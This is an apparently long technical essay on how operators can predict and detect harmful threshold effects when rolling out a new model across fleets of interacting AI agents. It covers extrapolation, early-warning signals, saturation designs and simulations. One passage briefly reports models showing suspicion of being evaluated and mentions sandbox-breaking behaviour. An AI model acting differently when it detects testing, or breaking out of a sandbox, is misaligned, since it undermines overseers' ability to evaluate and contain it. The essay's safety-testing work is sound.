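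*Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (Demanet and Townsend, 2016) derives how far a smooth function can be extrapolated from imperfect measurements. The limit depends on how far the function extends beyond the data before it stops being smooth. Up to that limit, better measurements improve the predictions of the paper's method, though more slowly at greater distances from the data, and no other method can do substantially better in general. Beyond it, the predictions have no guaranteed accuracy. In the cascade model, even extremely accurate data from shares below 20% could therefore support predictions only up to a share of 63% at best.

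The theory also shows that, even for a curve without a jump, more accurate measurements can improve the extrapolation very slowly. Suppose the measurements cover shares from 0 to 10%, and the curve stays smooth out to twice as far from the middle of that range as full deployment is. Making the measurements ten times as accurate would then reduce the worst-case error at full deployment by only about 30%.

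### Estimators that use networks or time

Later methods add information to the population averages, such as who deals with whom or how outcomes develop over time. They replace the polynomial assumption with others, which many thresholds also violate.

In *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out*, Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie (2023) use rollout data to choose among several models of interference. They leave out each stage in turn, fit each model to the other stages, and check how well it predicts the missing one. They then keep the model with the smallest average error. This tests predictions only at shares the rollout has already reached. In the fleet that jumps at 23%, a model with no effect and a model with the correct jump would predict the stages up to 10% equally well. The method's theoretical guarantees also require the true model to be among the candidates.

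*Just Ramp-up* (Chen and Li, 2024) instead pools data from several stages and trains one model to predict each agent's outcome from its own version and its partners' versions. Stages with different shares give the model a wider range of neighbourhoods to learn from, and this greatly reduced bias in the paper's simulations. The simulated shares were 2, 5, 10, 25 and 50%, and every data set in the main comparison included the 50% stage. That stage is past a threshold at 23%, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work for a rollout that has only reached 10%. The method also needs a map of the network.

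Another approach assumes that influence fades with distance. In *Linear Estimation of Global Average Treatment Effects*, Faridani and Niehaus (2024) suppose that an agent's outcome gets closer to its value at full deployment as copies fill a larger neighbourhood around it. If the remaining difference shrinks at least as fast as distance to the power −η, then with n agents, the error of the best estimator of the type they study shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(2 + 1/η)). With η = 1, halving the error takes eight times as many agents, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

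A local threshold is compatible with this assumption. An agent that reacts once five of its ten contacts are copies shows the full effect when all ten are, although a random 5% rollout almost never produces such a neighbourhood. Thresholds that involve the whole population violate the assumption when the fleet is well mixed or shares a single server, because no agent is far from any other and influence cannot fade with distance.

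The estimate can also depend on how the analyst defines a neighbourhood. Faridani and Niehaus reanalysed an experiment in Kenya that offered cash to eligible households in half of 653 villages. They estimated that treating every village would raise annual household consumption by $445, compared with $371 using the original study's regression. Most of the difference came from counting treated villages within 400 metres instead of 2 kilometres. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) also warns that estimates that assume influence fades may be biased, even if they converge on the right answer as the population grows.

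*Causal message passing* uses outcomes over time instead of a map of the network. The analyst learns a rule that predicts the distribution of outcomes in one period from the previous period's outcomes and the current treatments. The analyst then applies the rule repeatedly to the data from before the rollout, as if everyone were treated. In *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) show that this works only if the rule is continuous and agents influence each other in the same way whatever share of them is treated. They say the method's central assumption fails under threshold dynamics, where peer influence starts only after a critical mass has adopted the treatment.

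The cascade model poses another difficulty because its rule depends on how copies respond to each level of activity. With 20% copies, only about 1% of the fleet is active, so the data don't show how copies respond when 30% is active. *Higher-Order Causal Message Passing for Experimentation with Complex Interference* (2024) uses machine learning to capture interference that grows or weakens as treatment spreads, but a more flexible model still has to learn from conditions that have occurred.

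The method looks useful where its assumptions hold. *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* (Tan, Shirani and colleagues, 2026) applied it to two field experiments with about 7,000 and 4,000 units. It agreed with a method that used the full network on the direction of every effect, and on statistical significance for the main measure. The full-network method also gave only an estimate, so the agreement does not show that either method predicted full deployment correctly. In a simulated election campaign with 20,000 users, Shirani and Bayati found that causal message passing overestimated the effect of a weak message, even with data from shares up to 80%, because people's intention to vote was rising anyway as election day approached.

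### When knowledge of the mechanism justifies extrapolation

The argument from two curves assumes that the operator knows only the measurements. The best reply is that someone who knows how the system works may be able to rule out the curve that jumps. A limit on how steep or curved F(p) can be justifies extrapolation, provided the limit comes from the mechanism and not from the same small-share data.

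A limit on how much one agent can affect the fleet's failures also limits the slope of F(p). Suppose each agent does one task per round, and switching any single agent to the new model adds at most 0.05 failures per round across the whole fleet. Then F(p) can rise by at most 5 points between 0 and 100%, and by at most 4.5 points between 10 and 100%. A fleet that fails on 1.32% of tasks at a 10% share will fail on at most 5.82% at full deployment. An error of 0.1 points in the measured failure rate moves this limit by only 0.1 points.

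The design of the fleet might provide such a guarantee. For example, each agent's output might reach only three others, with a reliable check that stops those three from passing errors on. Systems with a threshold typically have no small limit on how much one more copy can change the outcome. Near the percolation threshold, one more copy can connect two large clusters, and at a tipping point, one more can shift the entire population.

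Limits on curvature are weaker. If the second derivative of F never exceeds K in absolute value, a straight line through the values at 0 and 10% misses F(1) by at most 0.45K. In the example where failures grow with the square of the share, K is 64 percentage points. The line predicts 4.2%, with a possible error of 28.8 points either way, and the true value of 33% is at the upper end of that range.

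Sometimes an operator knows only the general shape of the curve. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes bounds that the economist Charles Manski derived for responses that never fall as treatment increases, with or without diminishing returns. If extra copies never reduce failures, the same measurements imply only that the failure rate at full deployment will be at least 1.32%. If each additional copy also adds no more failures than the one before, the rate cannot exceed 4.2%.

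Diminishing returns are plausible when copies compete for something scarce, as rerouted drivers in the Bay Area simulations competed for space on quieter roads. Assuming diminishing returns is dangerous when a harm requires copies to meet. In this example, the true rate of 33% is almost eight times the supposed maximum.

Knowing the full mechanism is better still, and can reveal a threshold in advance. The earlier server was busy 55% of the time before the rollout, and each copy sends twice as many requests as an older agent. Response times rise by 6.5% at a 5% share and by 13.9% at a 10% share. A quadratic through these values predicts that full deployment will make responses four times as slow. But an operator who knows the queueing formula needs only the number of requests per copy, which a small canary measures well, to calculate that the server will overload once the share passes 82%.

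Companies can use this approach when they control how users interact, as a ride-hailing platform does when its algorithm matches passengers with cars. Bright and colleagues therefore use a partial experiment to estimate how many requests would arrive if everyone had a discount and if nobody did, run the matching algorithm on both, and compare the results. They prove that this estimate is unbiased in the limit of a very large market, although it can be biased in a smaller one. They also develop an estimator that values each extra request by what it adds to the whole system, so a ride taken from another passenger does not count as a full gain. In simulations with New York taxi and ride-hailing data, this estimator nearly matched the true total effect.

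Related methods exist for queues and for city-wide data. Li, Johari and colleagues found in *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (2023) that using a queueing model can make estimates materially more accurate than the standard analysis of experiments that switch a whole system on and off. *Global Average Treatment Effects for Individualized Randomization Experiments with Aggregate Data* (2026) predicts the revenue effect of a passenger subsidy from city totals by modelling how the subsidy changes supply and demand.

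For language-model agents, the closest equivalent is Baumann and Starnini's prediction of cascades from the measured responses of individual agents. But their agents saw very little information, and nobody has a comparable algorithm or queueing formula for agents that exchange free text and use shared tools.

If the operator can only guess at a limit on the omitted interactions, Loomba and Eckles suggest a sensitivity analysis that tries various limits and reports how the range of possible outcomes widens as the target share moves away from the data. An operator can also work backwards from the worst acceptable outcome. Suppose a fleet fails on 1.32% of tasks at a 10% share, and a 10% failure rate at full deployment would be unacceptable. To reach that rate, each additional agent switched to the new model would have to add about 0.1 failures per round on average across the fleet. If the agents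 are isolated, the new copies would have to fail on about ten percentage points more of their own tasks than older agents do, and the canary would already have shown this. If every agent has eight partners that may pass its errors on, the operator cannot rule out a 10% failure rate so easily.

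## Warning signs below a threshold

Averages could not distinguish the fleet whose failures jump at a 23% share from the fleet whose failures never change. But a rollout also produces other data, such as how far each error spreads and how quickly behaviour returns to normal after a disturbance. The fourth premise of the argument against small rollouts, that none of this data indicates a threshold ahead, is true for only some thresholds.

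### Outbreaks that grow while the average stays flat

Percolation is the most favourable case. In the earlier random network of 10,000 agents with an average of c = 8 partners each, the number of copies that one error reaches below the threshold has a mean of 1/(1 − pc) and a variance of pc/(1 − pc)³.

| Share of copies | Average outbreak | Standard deviation | Part of the fleet affected | 1 ÷ average outbreak |
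|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.19 copies | 0.5 | 0.012% | 0.84 |
| 5% | 1.67 copies | 1.4 | 0.017% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 5 copies | 10 | 0.05% | 0.20 |

All three stages would look the same on a chart of fleet-wide failures, but the standard deviation of outbreak size grows about twentyfold because a few outbreaks become much larger than the rest.

The last column equals 1 − pc, which falls in a straight line as the share grows. A line through 0.84 at 2% and 0.60 at 5% reaches zero at 12.5%, which is the true threshold. This estimate has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points because chance affects which agents receive the model. Since a lone copy can reach only itself, the line must equal 1 when the share is zero. Drawing the line from that point through the 5% measurement reduces the standard error to about 1.6 points.

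To do this, the operator must know which copies deal with each other, or trace each error from copy to copy. Counting failures per agent is not enough. Tracing is better when copies pass an error on only some of the time, because the traced outbreaks reflect how often that happens. The operator must also average over copies rather than clusters, so that a cluster of five counts five times. Averaging over clusters would put the predicted threshold at 25%, twice the true value.

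The line is straight only on random networks of this type. In the earlier fleet, where 10% of agents have 44 partners and the rest have 4, the inverse is 0.90 at a 1% share and 0.76 at 2%. The line through these values reaches zero at about 7%, although the threshold is 4%. A map of links between copies also leaves out routes through older agents that pass the error on. It does not reveal a coming jump in behaviour that needs three participating partners, which on the original network could sustain itself only once copies reached a 42% share.

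### Slower recovery from disturbances

An operator who cannot map the links can still watch how behaviour changes over time. Many systems return to normal more and more slowly as they approach a tipping point, which is known as *critical slowing down*. Dakos (2011), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, explains it in a chapter based on a 2009 review by Scheffer and others, using a system whose state x follows

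dx/dt = γ(x − a)(x − b),

where γ is positive and a is smaller than b. The state a is stable, and b marks the edge of its basin of attraction. After a small disturbance ε, the system is at a + ε, and to a close approximation

dε/dt = λε, with λ = −γ(b − a).

The disturbance therefore shrinks exponentially. If changing conditions halve the distance between a and b, recovery takes twice as long. When a and b meet, λ is zero and the system no longer recovers.

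Most real systems receive small disturbances all the time, so slow recovery can be detected without an experiment. Suppose a fraction α = e^λ of each deviation survives until the next measurement, and new disturbances have variance σ². The correlation between successive deviations, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is then α, and the variance of the deviations is σ²/(1 − α²). When α rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance grows about fourfold while the average stays at a.

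These signs appear when a system loses stability gradually. Small disturbances show only how the system behaves near its current state. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) points out that the method assumes a linear equation describes this behavior, an assumption that holds mainly when a slow change in conditions destroys the state.

The mean-field model of conventions that showed hysteresis loses stability in this way as the share of copies nears the tipping point of about 40%. In the table, a round is the time it takes each agent to update once, on average.

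| Share of copies | Use of the new convention | Recovery rate per round | Autocorrelation between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 3% | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 35% | 16% | 0.22 | 0.80 |

So the small shares do contain a faint trace of the threshold. An operator would need about 15,000 rounds at each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in autocorrelation between 5% and 10%, and about 1,000 to have the same chance of detecting the change between 5% and 20%.

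Predicting where the threshold lies is harder. The recovery rate falls slowly at first and then faster, so a straight line through the early values overestimates the threshold. This is dangerous because a rollout could pass the real threshold before it reaches the predicted one. The line through the values at 5% and 10% puts the threshold at a 70% share, and the line through those at 10% and 20% puts it at 59%.

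### Jumps that give no warning

In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) describe three kinds of sudden change that may occur without early warning signs. A large outside shock can push a system into another stable state. A chance fluctuation can do the same while the old state remains stable. Conditions can also pass the threshold too quickly for a trend to appear.

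Rollouts are prone to the last of these. A schedule that goes from 20% to 50% would skip the part of the table where recovery slows most. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) measured this problem in a heated apparatus in which sound waves suddenly grow loud. The warning time shrank as the experimenters changed the heating faster, following an inverse power law.

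In other cases the old state never becomes less stable. The copies described earlier gain by switching to a new message format only if at least a third of their partners use it. If a few copies switch by mistake, they gain nothing and switch back, whether the copies' share is 5% or 90%. Above one third, a second stable state exists, but no small disturbance reveals it. The fourth premise holds completely in this case.

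Slowing down can also occur in a quantity that nobody measures. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) says the usual method assumes that the slowing appears in the measured quantity and that the reference state is a fixed point. It adds that some systems behave chaotically for arbitrarily long periods before they tip, which makes a useful warning extremely hard to define.

### False alarms and missed alarms

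Dakos found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt climate shifts in the Earth's past. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in which researchers gradually increased predation by fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake. Both variance and autocorrelation rose before the food web shifted.

Studies of known collapses can make early warning signals look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) simulated systems whose stability never changed and selected the runs that collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation can rise in those runs too, because a system that drifts by chance towards the edge of its basin looks as if it were recovering slowly. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signals but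 never undergo a critical transition.

A fair test of warning signs needs both systems that tipped and systems that did not. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested such signs on long plankton records from nine lakes. They treated each lake's plant and animal plankton as separate communities, and classified only four of the 18 as having gone through a critical transition. Most indicators did no better than chance. One version of the machine-learning model EWSNet detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but correctly classified only 20% of the other records as having none. With its data scaled differently, the model detected 12% of the transitions and correctly classified 77% of the other records.

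The best overall indicator combined the records of several kinds of plankton. In yearly data, it detected 70% of transitions and correctly gave no alarm for 52% of the records without a transition. If an operator with an equally good indicator thought there was a 20% chance of a threshold ahead, an alarm would raise that chance to 27%, and the absence of an alarm would lower it to 13%.

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) found something similar in honeybee colonies, in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. Critical slowing down precedes colony collapse in their models, but in hive temperature records the expected trends barely distinguished colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature was a slightly better guide. The average could also be the better guide in the convention example, where use of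 the new convention more than triples between shares of 5% and 20% while the autocorrelation rises by only about a quarter.

Fleets of software agents can produce much more data than lakes or hives. O'Brien and colleagues had between 97 and 342 monthly measurements per lake, whereas an operator could log thousands of rounds in a day. Frequent measurements make a weak trend easier to detect, but they do not show whether the trend comes from an approaching threshold or from a change in the agents' workload.

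### Tests with language-model agents

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for critical slowing down in communities of GPT-4o agents. The agents worked in shared factories, could give each other resources or attack each other, and dropped out when their resources ran out. The researchers instructed a share of the agents to adopt or reject a value such as benevolence. This share plays much the same role as the share of agents running a new model in a rollout, although every agent in the study ran the same model.

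Average population over the run often changed abruptly at intermediate shares. When agents rejected benevolence, the drop came at a share of around 25%. The researchers then measured autocorrelation with half of the agents given each instruction.

| Instruction to half of the agents | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Distance to the edge of the basin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Reject benevolence | 0.993 | 5.4 |
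| Reject power | 0.989 | 11.2 |
| Reject tradition | 0.958 | 21.4 |

The order is what the theory predicts, with autocorrelation highest where the basin is narrowest. Under the linear equation, even the small rise from 0.985 to 0.993 means that a disturbance takes about twice as long to fade. But Zhang and colleagues compared instructions at a single share and did not measure autocorrelation as the share rose, so the experiment does not show that a 5% or 10% stage would have given a warning.

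Growing fluctuations can also mislead. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) placed agents on square grids and varied a temperature setting. In all three models, fluctuations peaked at some temperature. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, correlations between agents never spanned the grid the way they would at a critical point, so an operator relying on the peak would have raised a false alarm.

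Some populations barely fluctuate. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) let groups of 20 Claude Opus 4.8 agents choose among 16 positions. One position paid a bonus for compliance, and a competing reward peaked at another. When the bonus was 6 and the peak reward was 3, all 20 agents chose the compliant position in every measured round of all eight runs, so there was no variance or autocorrelation to track. When the peak reward was 8.4, seven runs ended at or near the position where that reward peaked, and one ended almost fully compliant.

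### What repeated runs reveal

Qian's eight runs suggest that differences between populations are another kind of evidence. Near a jump, some populations tip and others do not, even under identical conditions, as happened with four and five language-model cars on Qi and Guan's ring. Comparing individual populations can therefore reveal a second stable state that is not visible in their average, even when each population looks steady on its own.

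*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) reports such mixed outcomes in networks of 30 agents running Qwen2.5-3B. The agents decided whether to accept a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, and the researchers varied how plausible the forecast was. Plausible forecasts consistently spread to most of the network, and implausible ones consistently failed to spread. At intermediate plausibility, repeated runs with the same forecast split into two groups, one with high acceptance and one with low. The experiment did not vary the share of copies, but a share near a tipping point should produce the same split.

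Repeated runs also have limits. In the convention example, both states exist only at shares between about 11% and 40%, so at 5% every run would end the same way, no matter how many were done. Flint and colleagues found that small groups of language models settled on different words in different runs, while groups above a certain size always settled on the same one. Small test populations may therefore split where a large fleet would not. Differences between runs also do not prove that a threshold exists, since the song recommendations in Hashemi and colleagues' worlds diverged when every agent ran the same model. Two separate clusters of outcomes that appear only over a narrow range of shares are better evidence.

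### Why a live rollout is only one run

A live fleet whose agents interact provides only one observation of whether tipping occurs. If 30% of such fleets would tip at the current share, a single rollout has a 70% chance of showing no tipping. With twenty isolated fleets, the chance that none would tip is less than one in a thousand. Adding agents to a single fleet does not similarly reduce the chance of missing the risk, because they tend to tip together or not at all.

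Watching one rollout for longer only partly substitutes for watching many. Boettiger and Hastings explain that rising variance and autocorrelation are in theory properties of many replicate systems. Analysts with only one system average over a moving window of time instead, which assumes that a single history visits the same range of states as many separate ones would. That assumption can fail because a population with two stable states may stay in one of them for the whole rollout.

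The exception is *flickering*, in which strong disturbances push a system back and forth between its two states before it settles in the new one. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes lake sediments that recorded such swings between clear and turbid water years before the lake became permanently turbid. In a large fleet, chance fluctuations largely cancel out, so flickering is less likely.

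Some operators have many runs without planning them. A company whose customers each keep a separate group of agents could compare the groups if it records the share of copies in each. But if the agents can all write to the same message board or tool registry, one group's behaviour can spread to the others, and the groups no longer count as separate runs.

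## Testing and predicting behaviour at high shares

An operator whose agents work in separate groups can also choose how many copies each group gets, so some groups can have a high share of copies even in a small rollout. The third premise of the argument against small rollouts, that every neighbourhood stays near the average share, holds only when copies are assigned at random. Operators can also run populations made up only of copies, away from customers, or measure how individual agents respond and calculate what a whole population would do.

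### Placing copies together

Giving the model to a random 5% of sellers across 10,000 four-seller markets produces, on average, 0.06 markets where all four sellers use it. Giving it to every seller in 500 randomly chosen markets uses the same 2,000 copies and produces 500 such markets. Statisticians call this second method *cluster randomisation* because it randomly selects whole groups instead of individuals.

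A *randomised saturation design* is more flexible. It assigns each group a random target share, called its saturation, then randomly picks which copies in the group make up that share. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) treats cluster randomisation as the special case in which every saturation is either 0 or 100%. If every group has the same saturation, the design is an ordinary random rollout done group by group.

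Suppose a fleet of 10,000 agents consists of 100 communities of 100. The operator could raise the new model's share to 25, 50, 75 and 100%, using two communities for each level, and leave the other 92 alone. This takes 500 copies of the new model, or 5% of the fleet, yet it lets the operator observe how communities respond at shares up to 100%. If a threshold lies at 40%, behaviour will stay the same in the communities at 25% and change in those at 50% and above.

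Two communities per level are too few for a statistical test between neighbouring levels. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu and Shaikh, 2026) develops tests that compare untreated units, here the older agents, at different saturations. A randomisation test reshuffles the levels among the communities and counts how often the resulting difference is as large as the real one. Two communities at 25% and two at 50% allow only six arrangements, so even the clearest result would arise by chance one time in six. Four communities at each level allow 70 arrangements. Another test in the paper checks whether outcomes ever fall as saturation rises, which could help expose a reversal like the one in Rome's traffic.

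Small groups limit how finely the saturation, or share of upgraded copies, can vary. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) assumes that different saturations give different numbers of treated units. A two-seller market can hold only zero, one or two upgraded copies, so it allows only three saturations. According to *Causal clustering* (2023), intermediate saturations increase the worst-case bias when estimating the total effect, although they are useful for measuring how units affect each other. An operator who wants only the total effect should therefore compare fully upgraded communities with untouched ones, but finding a threshold requires intermediate saturations.

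### Links that cross community borders

Placing copies together raises local density only if agents deal mainly with their own community. Let ℓ be the fraction of an agent's links that lead to other communities, s the share of copies in its own community and o the share elsewhere. Its local density is then

(1 − ℓ)s + ℓo.

With five of the 100 communities fully upgraded, about 4% of the agents outside any one of those five are copies. If a tenth of links run between communities, a copy's local density is about 0.90, compared with 0.05 in a random rollout of the same size.

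This leakage moves the apparent threshold. If there are few copies elsewhere, a threshold at local density p_c appears when the community's own share reaches about p_c/(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the fraction of links that lead outside the community. If a fifth of links lead outside, a threshold at 40% appears at 50%, and a threshold above 80% would not appear even in a fully upgraded community.

Near that limit, a small difference in leakage can reverse the result. In the earlier bootstrap example, where a copy joined once three of its partners were active, the jump came at a share of 73%. In a large, fully upgraded community with 25% of its links leading outside, about 92% of the copies would end up active. With 30% leading outside, only about 14% would, and the operator might wrongly conclude that the behaviour does not spread.

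Leakage is more of a problem for conventions, because agents outside the community actively support the old one. In the mean-field model, a fully upgraded community whose copies have a leaning of 0.3 towards a new convention tips only if fewer than about 12% of its links lead outside. In the same model, these copies tipped a well-mixed fleet at an 84% share, when the other 16% of agents were older ones. The limit is lower for the community because agents outside it mostly meet each other and stay with the old convention, while older agents in a well-mixed fleet partly follow the copies they meet, which weakens their resistance.

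A test confined to one community also cannot show an outbreak larger than that community. Suppose an error spreads to all 100 agents in a community, where each agent has eight partners and a tenth of their links lead outside. About 80 links then connect the community to outside agents. During the test, nearly all of these links lead to older agents, which may stop the error, but at full deployment they all lead to copies of the new model.

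### Raising the share inside a chosen part of the fleet

Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues concentrate the new model in part of the fleet and raise its share there gradually. If at most a share p of the whole fleet may run the new model, the operator chooses a higher share q to reach within that part. The operator first selects a fraction p/q of the fleet, then raises the new model's share within it in steps, up to q. The rest of the fleet keeps the older model.

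With p = 5% and q = 50%, the operator would select ten of the 100 communities and measure them at 0, 25 and 50%. A quadratic fitted to these results multiplies measurement errors by about 10 when extrapolated to full deployment, compared with about 1,900 for a rollout that stops at 5% everywhere. Each average is about three times as noisy because it covers only a tenth of the fleet, but the prediction is still far more precise.

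The cost is bias, because the test misses effects that pass between selected and unselected agents. Let C be the part of the total effect that comes from sets of copies in more than one community. If copies only ever add to the outcome, the size of the bias is at most

[(q − p)/q] × C,

which is 0.9C in this example. The estimate is then always too low, which is the dangerous direction if the outcome is a harm.

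Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated the two-stage method on a network of products that Amazon customers bought together, with treatment limited to 10% of products and interactions among up to three products. The mean squared error was 38 for an ordinary rollout and 0.32 for the two-stage method when the first-stage products were selected at random. Selecting whole clusters instead reduced the error to 0.22 with clusters based on product categories and 0.024 with clusters based on a full map of the links. The category clusters cut about five times as many links as the clusters based on the full map. When interactions involved at most two products, however, the two-stage method was not clearly better than an ordinary rollout.

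Communities with few outside links often consist of similar agents, so they may differ from the rest of the fleet. A legal department, for example, might be easy to isolate but a poor guide to the sales department. If five of 100 communities get the model, differences between communities alone give the estimated total effect a standard error of 0.44 times the standard deviation across communities, however many agents each community contains. With 50 of 1,000 communities, the multiple falls to 0.14.

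The best choice for detecting thresholds is often q = 100%. At q = 50%, a jump at 73% stays as hidden inside the selected communities as it would in a random rollout. At q = 100%, the two-stage method becomes plain cluster randomisation, which needs no polynomial. But setting q to 100% also exposes the people in those communities to the full harm, and if the change is a tipping point, withdrawing the copies may not reverse it.

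### Populations made only of copies

A closed population has no outside links and no customers to harm. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested groups of up to 256 agents built with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to describe a strategy for a game in plain language and then turn it into code. Half of the instructions asked for a strategy that served the group ("Collective"), and half for one that served the agent itself ("Selfish"). They collected 9,216 strategies, and running these as code made it practical to repeat each mix of the two kinds 200 times.

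The strategies played three games for 20 rounds each. In the public goods game, a player could give up one point, which became two points shared equally among everyone. In the collective risk game, everyone received two points if at least half of the group gave up one point. In the third game, players harvested a common stock that regrew more slowly if they took too much. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

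In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude and GPT when the share of Collective strategies fell to around 40%. Many of these strategies cooperated only while a sizeable minority of others did, a condition much like the personal thresholds behind cascades. Gemini's groups kept good welfare even when every strategy was Selfish. In the harvesting game, Gemini's groups of four did well whatever the mix of strategies, but its groups of 64 reached only half of the possible welfare range even when every strategy was Collective.

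Each of these groups used strategies from a single model, so the share of copies was always 100%. What users ask for can therefore determine which side of a threshold the outcome falls on at full deployment. Users may also change their requests. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to imitate the model and instruction of peers with higher payoffs. In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with Selfish strategies, and welfare fell to between 4% and 23% of the possible range.

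Developers publish few tests of this kind. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) found only two examples in the documents that developers release with new models. One was a set of basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and the other was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic lists multi-agent orchestration among the capabilities it tested in Claude Opus 5. Such tests measure how well a team completes a task, not whether harmful behaviour appears above some share.

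Large closed populations are feasible. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a team of agents that wrote a computer-checked proof in just under two weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that 1,000 Fable agents later formalized the proof in 30 hours, and that more than 1,000 agents built a prototype operating system in eight days. But these were cooperative projects with one goal, and in the proof a checker rejected every invalid step, so an error that would spread from copy to copy in an ordinary fleet could not survive.

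### What a closed population leaves out

The games of Willis and colleagues offered two actions, fixed strategies and no communication. Deployed agents can negotiate, change their plans and act on information that no game contains. Group size also limits what tests can show. Gemini's results differed between groups of four and 64, and an operator may be able to afford only a few dozen live agents.

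A closed test, which leaves out older agents, can miss a problem that exists only in a mixed fleet. Suppose copies of the new model and older agents cannot read each other's file formats. If agents pair at random and copies make up a share p of the fleet, the fraction of exchanges that fail is 2p(1 − p). Half of all exchanges fail when copies make up 50% of the fleet, but none fail when there are no copies or only copies, so a closed test would find nothing wrong.

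The starting state can change the result of a test of conventions. In the earlier model, copies with a leaning of 0.2 never tipped a fleet that already followed the old convention. But a closed population of these copies would settle on the new convention if it started evenly split, so the test would give a false alarm. To imitate an upgrade, the tester should first fill the agents' memories and shared files with the old convention.

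Tests that contain only copies of a model also leave out people. Customers may interrupt a cascade by complaining, correcting an error or abandoning an agent, or they may spread it by repeating what an agent told them. Copies may also behave differently in a test because they recognise it as one. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two newest Claude models expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Testing more copies does not solve this problem if they all react to the same clue.

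### Calculating a population from its agents

Researchers can simulate a population from measured responses instead of running it, as Baumann and Starnini did for posts on a social network. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to agents that exchange written messages. They ran about 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents. Each agent answered a two-option mathematics question or said whether it agreed with a political statement. Friendly or unfriendly links connected the agents, and for eight rounds each agent read its partners' latest messages and answered again.

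The researchers then fitted a rule for an agent's next opinion, coded as 1 or −1. In simplified notation, the probability that agent i chooses 1 is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), with x = aFᵢ + uUᵢ + gᵢ.

Here Fᵢ is the sum of the opinions of agent i's friendly partners, Uᵢ is the same sum for unfriendly partners, and gᵢ is the agent's own leaning on the question. The weights a and u come from observed changes of opinion. Across four models and both types of question, a ranged from 0.99 to 3.03, while u never exceeded 0.73 and was negative in two of the eight cases. Friendly partners therefore attracted agents much more strongly than unfriendly ones repelled them, which favours agreement over a lasting split.

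El and colleagues tested the rule on new questions. Their accuracy measure gives equal weight to agents that change their answers and agents that do not, so guessing scores 50%.

| Groups | Predicting the next round | Predicting all rounds from the first opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Four small models, tested separately | 75–86% | 61–77% |
| GPT-4o-mini on new types of network | 85–98% | 60–89% |
| Mixed group of 64, political statements | 82% | 70% |
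| Mixed group of 64, mathematics | 80% | 67% |

The mixed group had 32 agents running GPT-5.6-sol and 32 running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the rule predicted both about equally well. This is encouraging for rollouts, which also mix models. But the test covered only an even split, so it doesn't show whether weights fitted at a 5% share of copies would still hold at 95%.

Errors accumulate over the rounds, and some uncertainty is unavoidable. When El and colleagues repeated a run with the same agents, links and question, the group often ended differently. The rule was better at predicting how common each type of outcome was, with an average error of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics. Such a forecast could help an operator decide on full deployment, since the chance that a fleet tips matters more than which agents change their answers.

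Simulating the fitted rule can also locate a threshold. El and colleagues varied the amount of randomness in their simulations and found a critical level below which groups form firm opinions and above which opinions stay weak. Every population they fitted was below that level. An operator could simulate different shares of copies of the new model in the same way, but would need separate measurements for the new and older models. The rule doesn't account for the content of messages, assumes fixed links between agents, and was fitted to agents with no memory of earlier rounds.

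### When agents do not act as the calculation assumes

*Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a calculated threshold directly. Agents looked for a hidden answer, such as the combination of settings behind a software fault. Each agent tested possible answers and reported the results to d partners, which could then discard wrong answers. The threshold is a number of partners, not a share of copies, but the calculation likewise predicts group behaviour from individual behaviour.

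In a simplified version with one test per agent in each round, every surviving wrong answer branches into b more detailed ones, and each report a partner sends rules out a given wrong answer with probability q. The number of wrong answers is then multiplied in each round by about

b(1 − q)^d.

The search converges on the right answer if this quantity is below 1. With b = 2 and q = 10%, the critical number of partners is 6.6, so seven are enough.

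Zheng and colleagues ran groups of 40 agents on three tasks. Agents that followed simple programmed rules closely matched the predicted thresholds. Results for language models depended on whether the software automatically sent every test result to partners or the agents chose what to report. The table shows the number of partners needed when the prompt asked agents to help the team.

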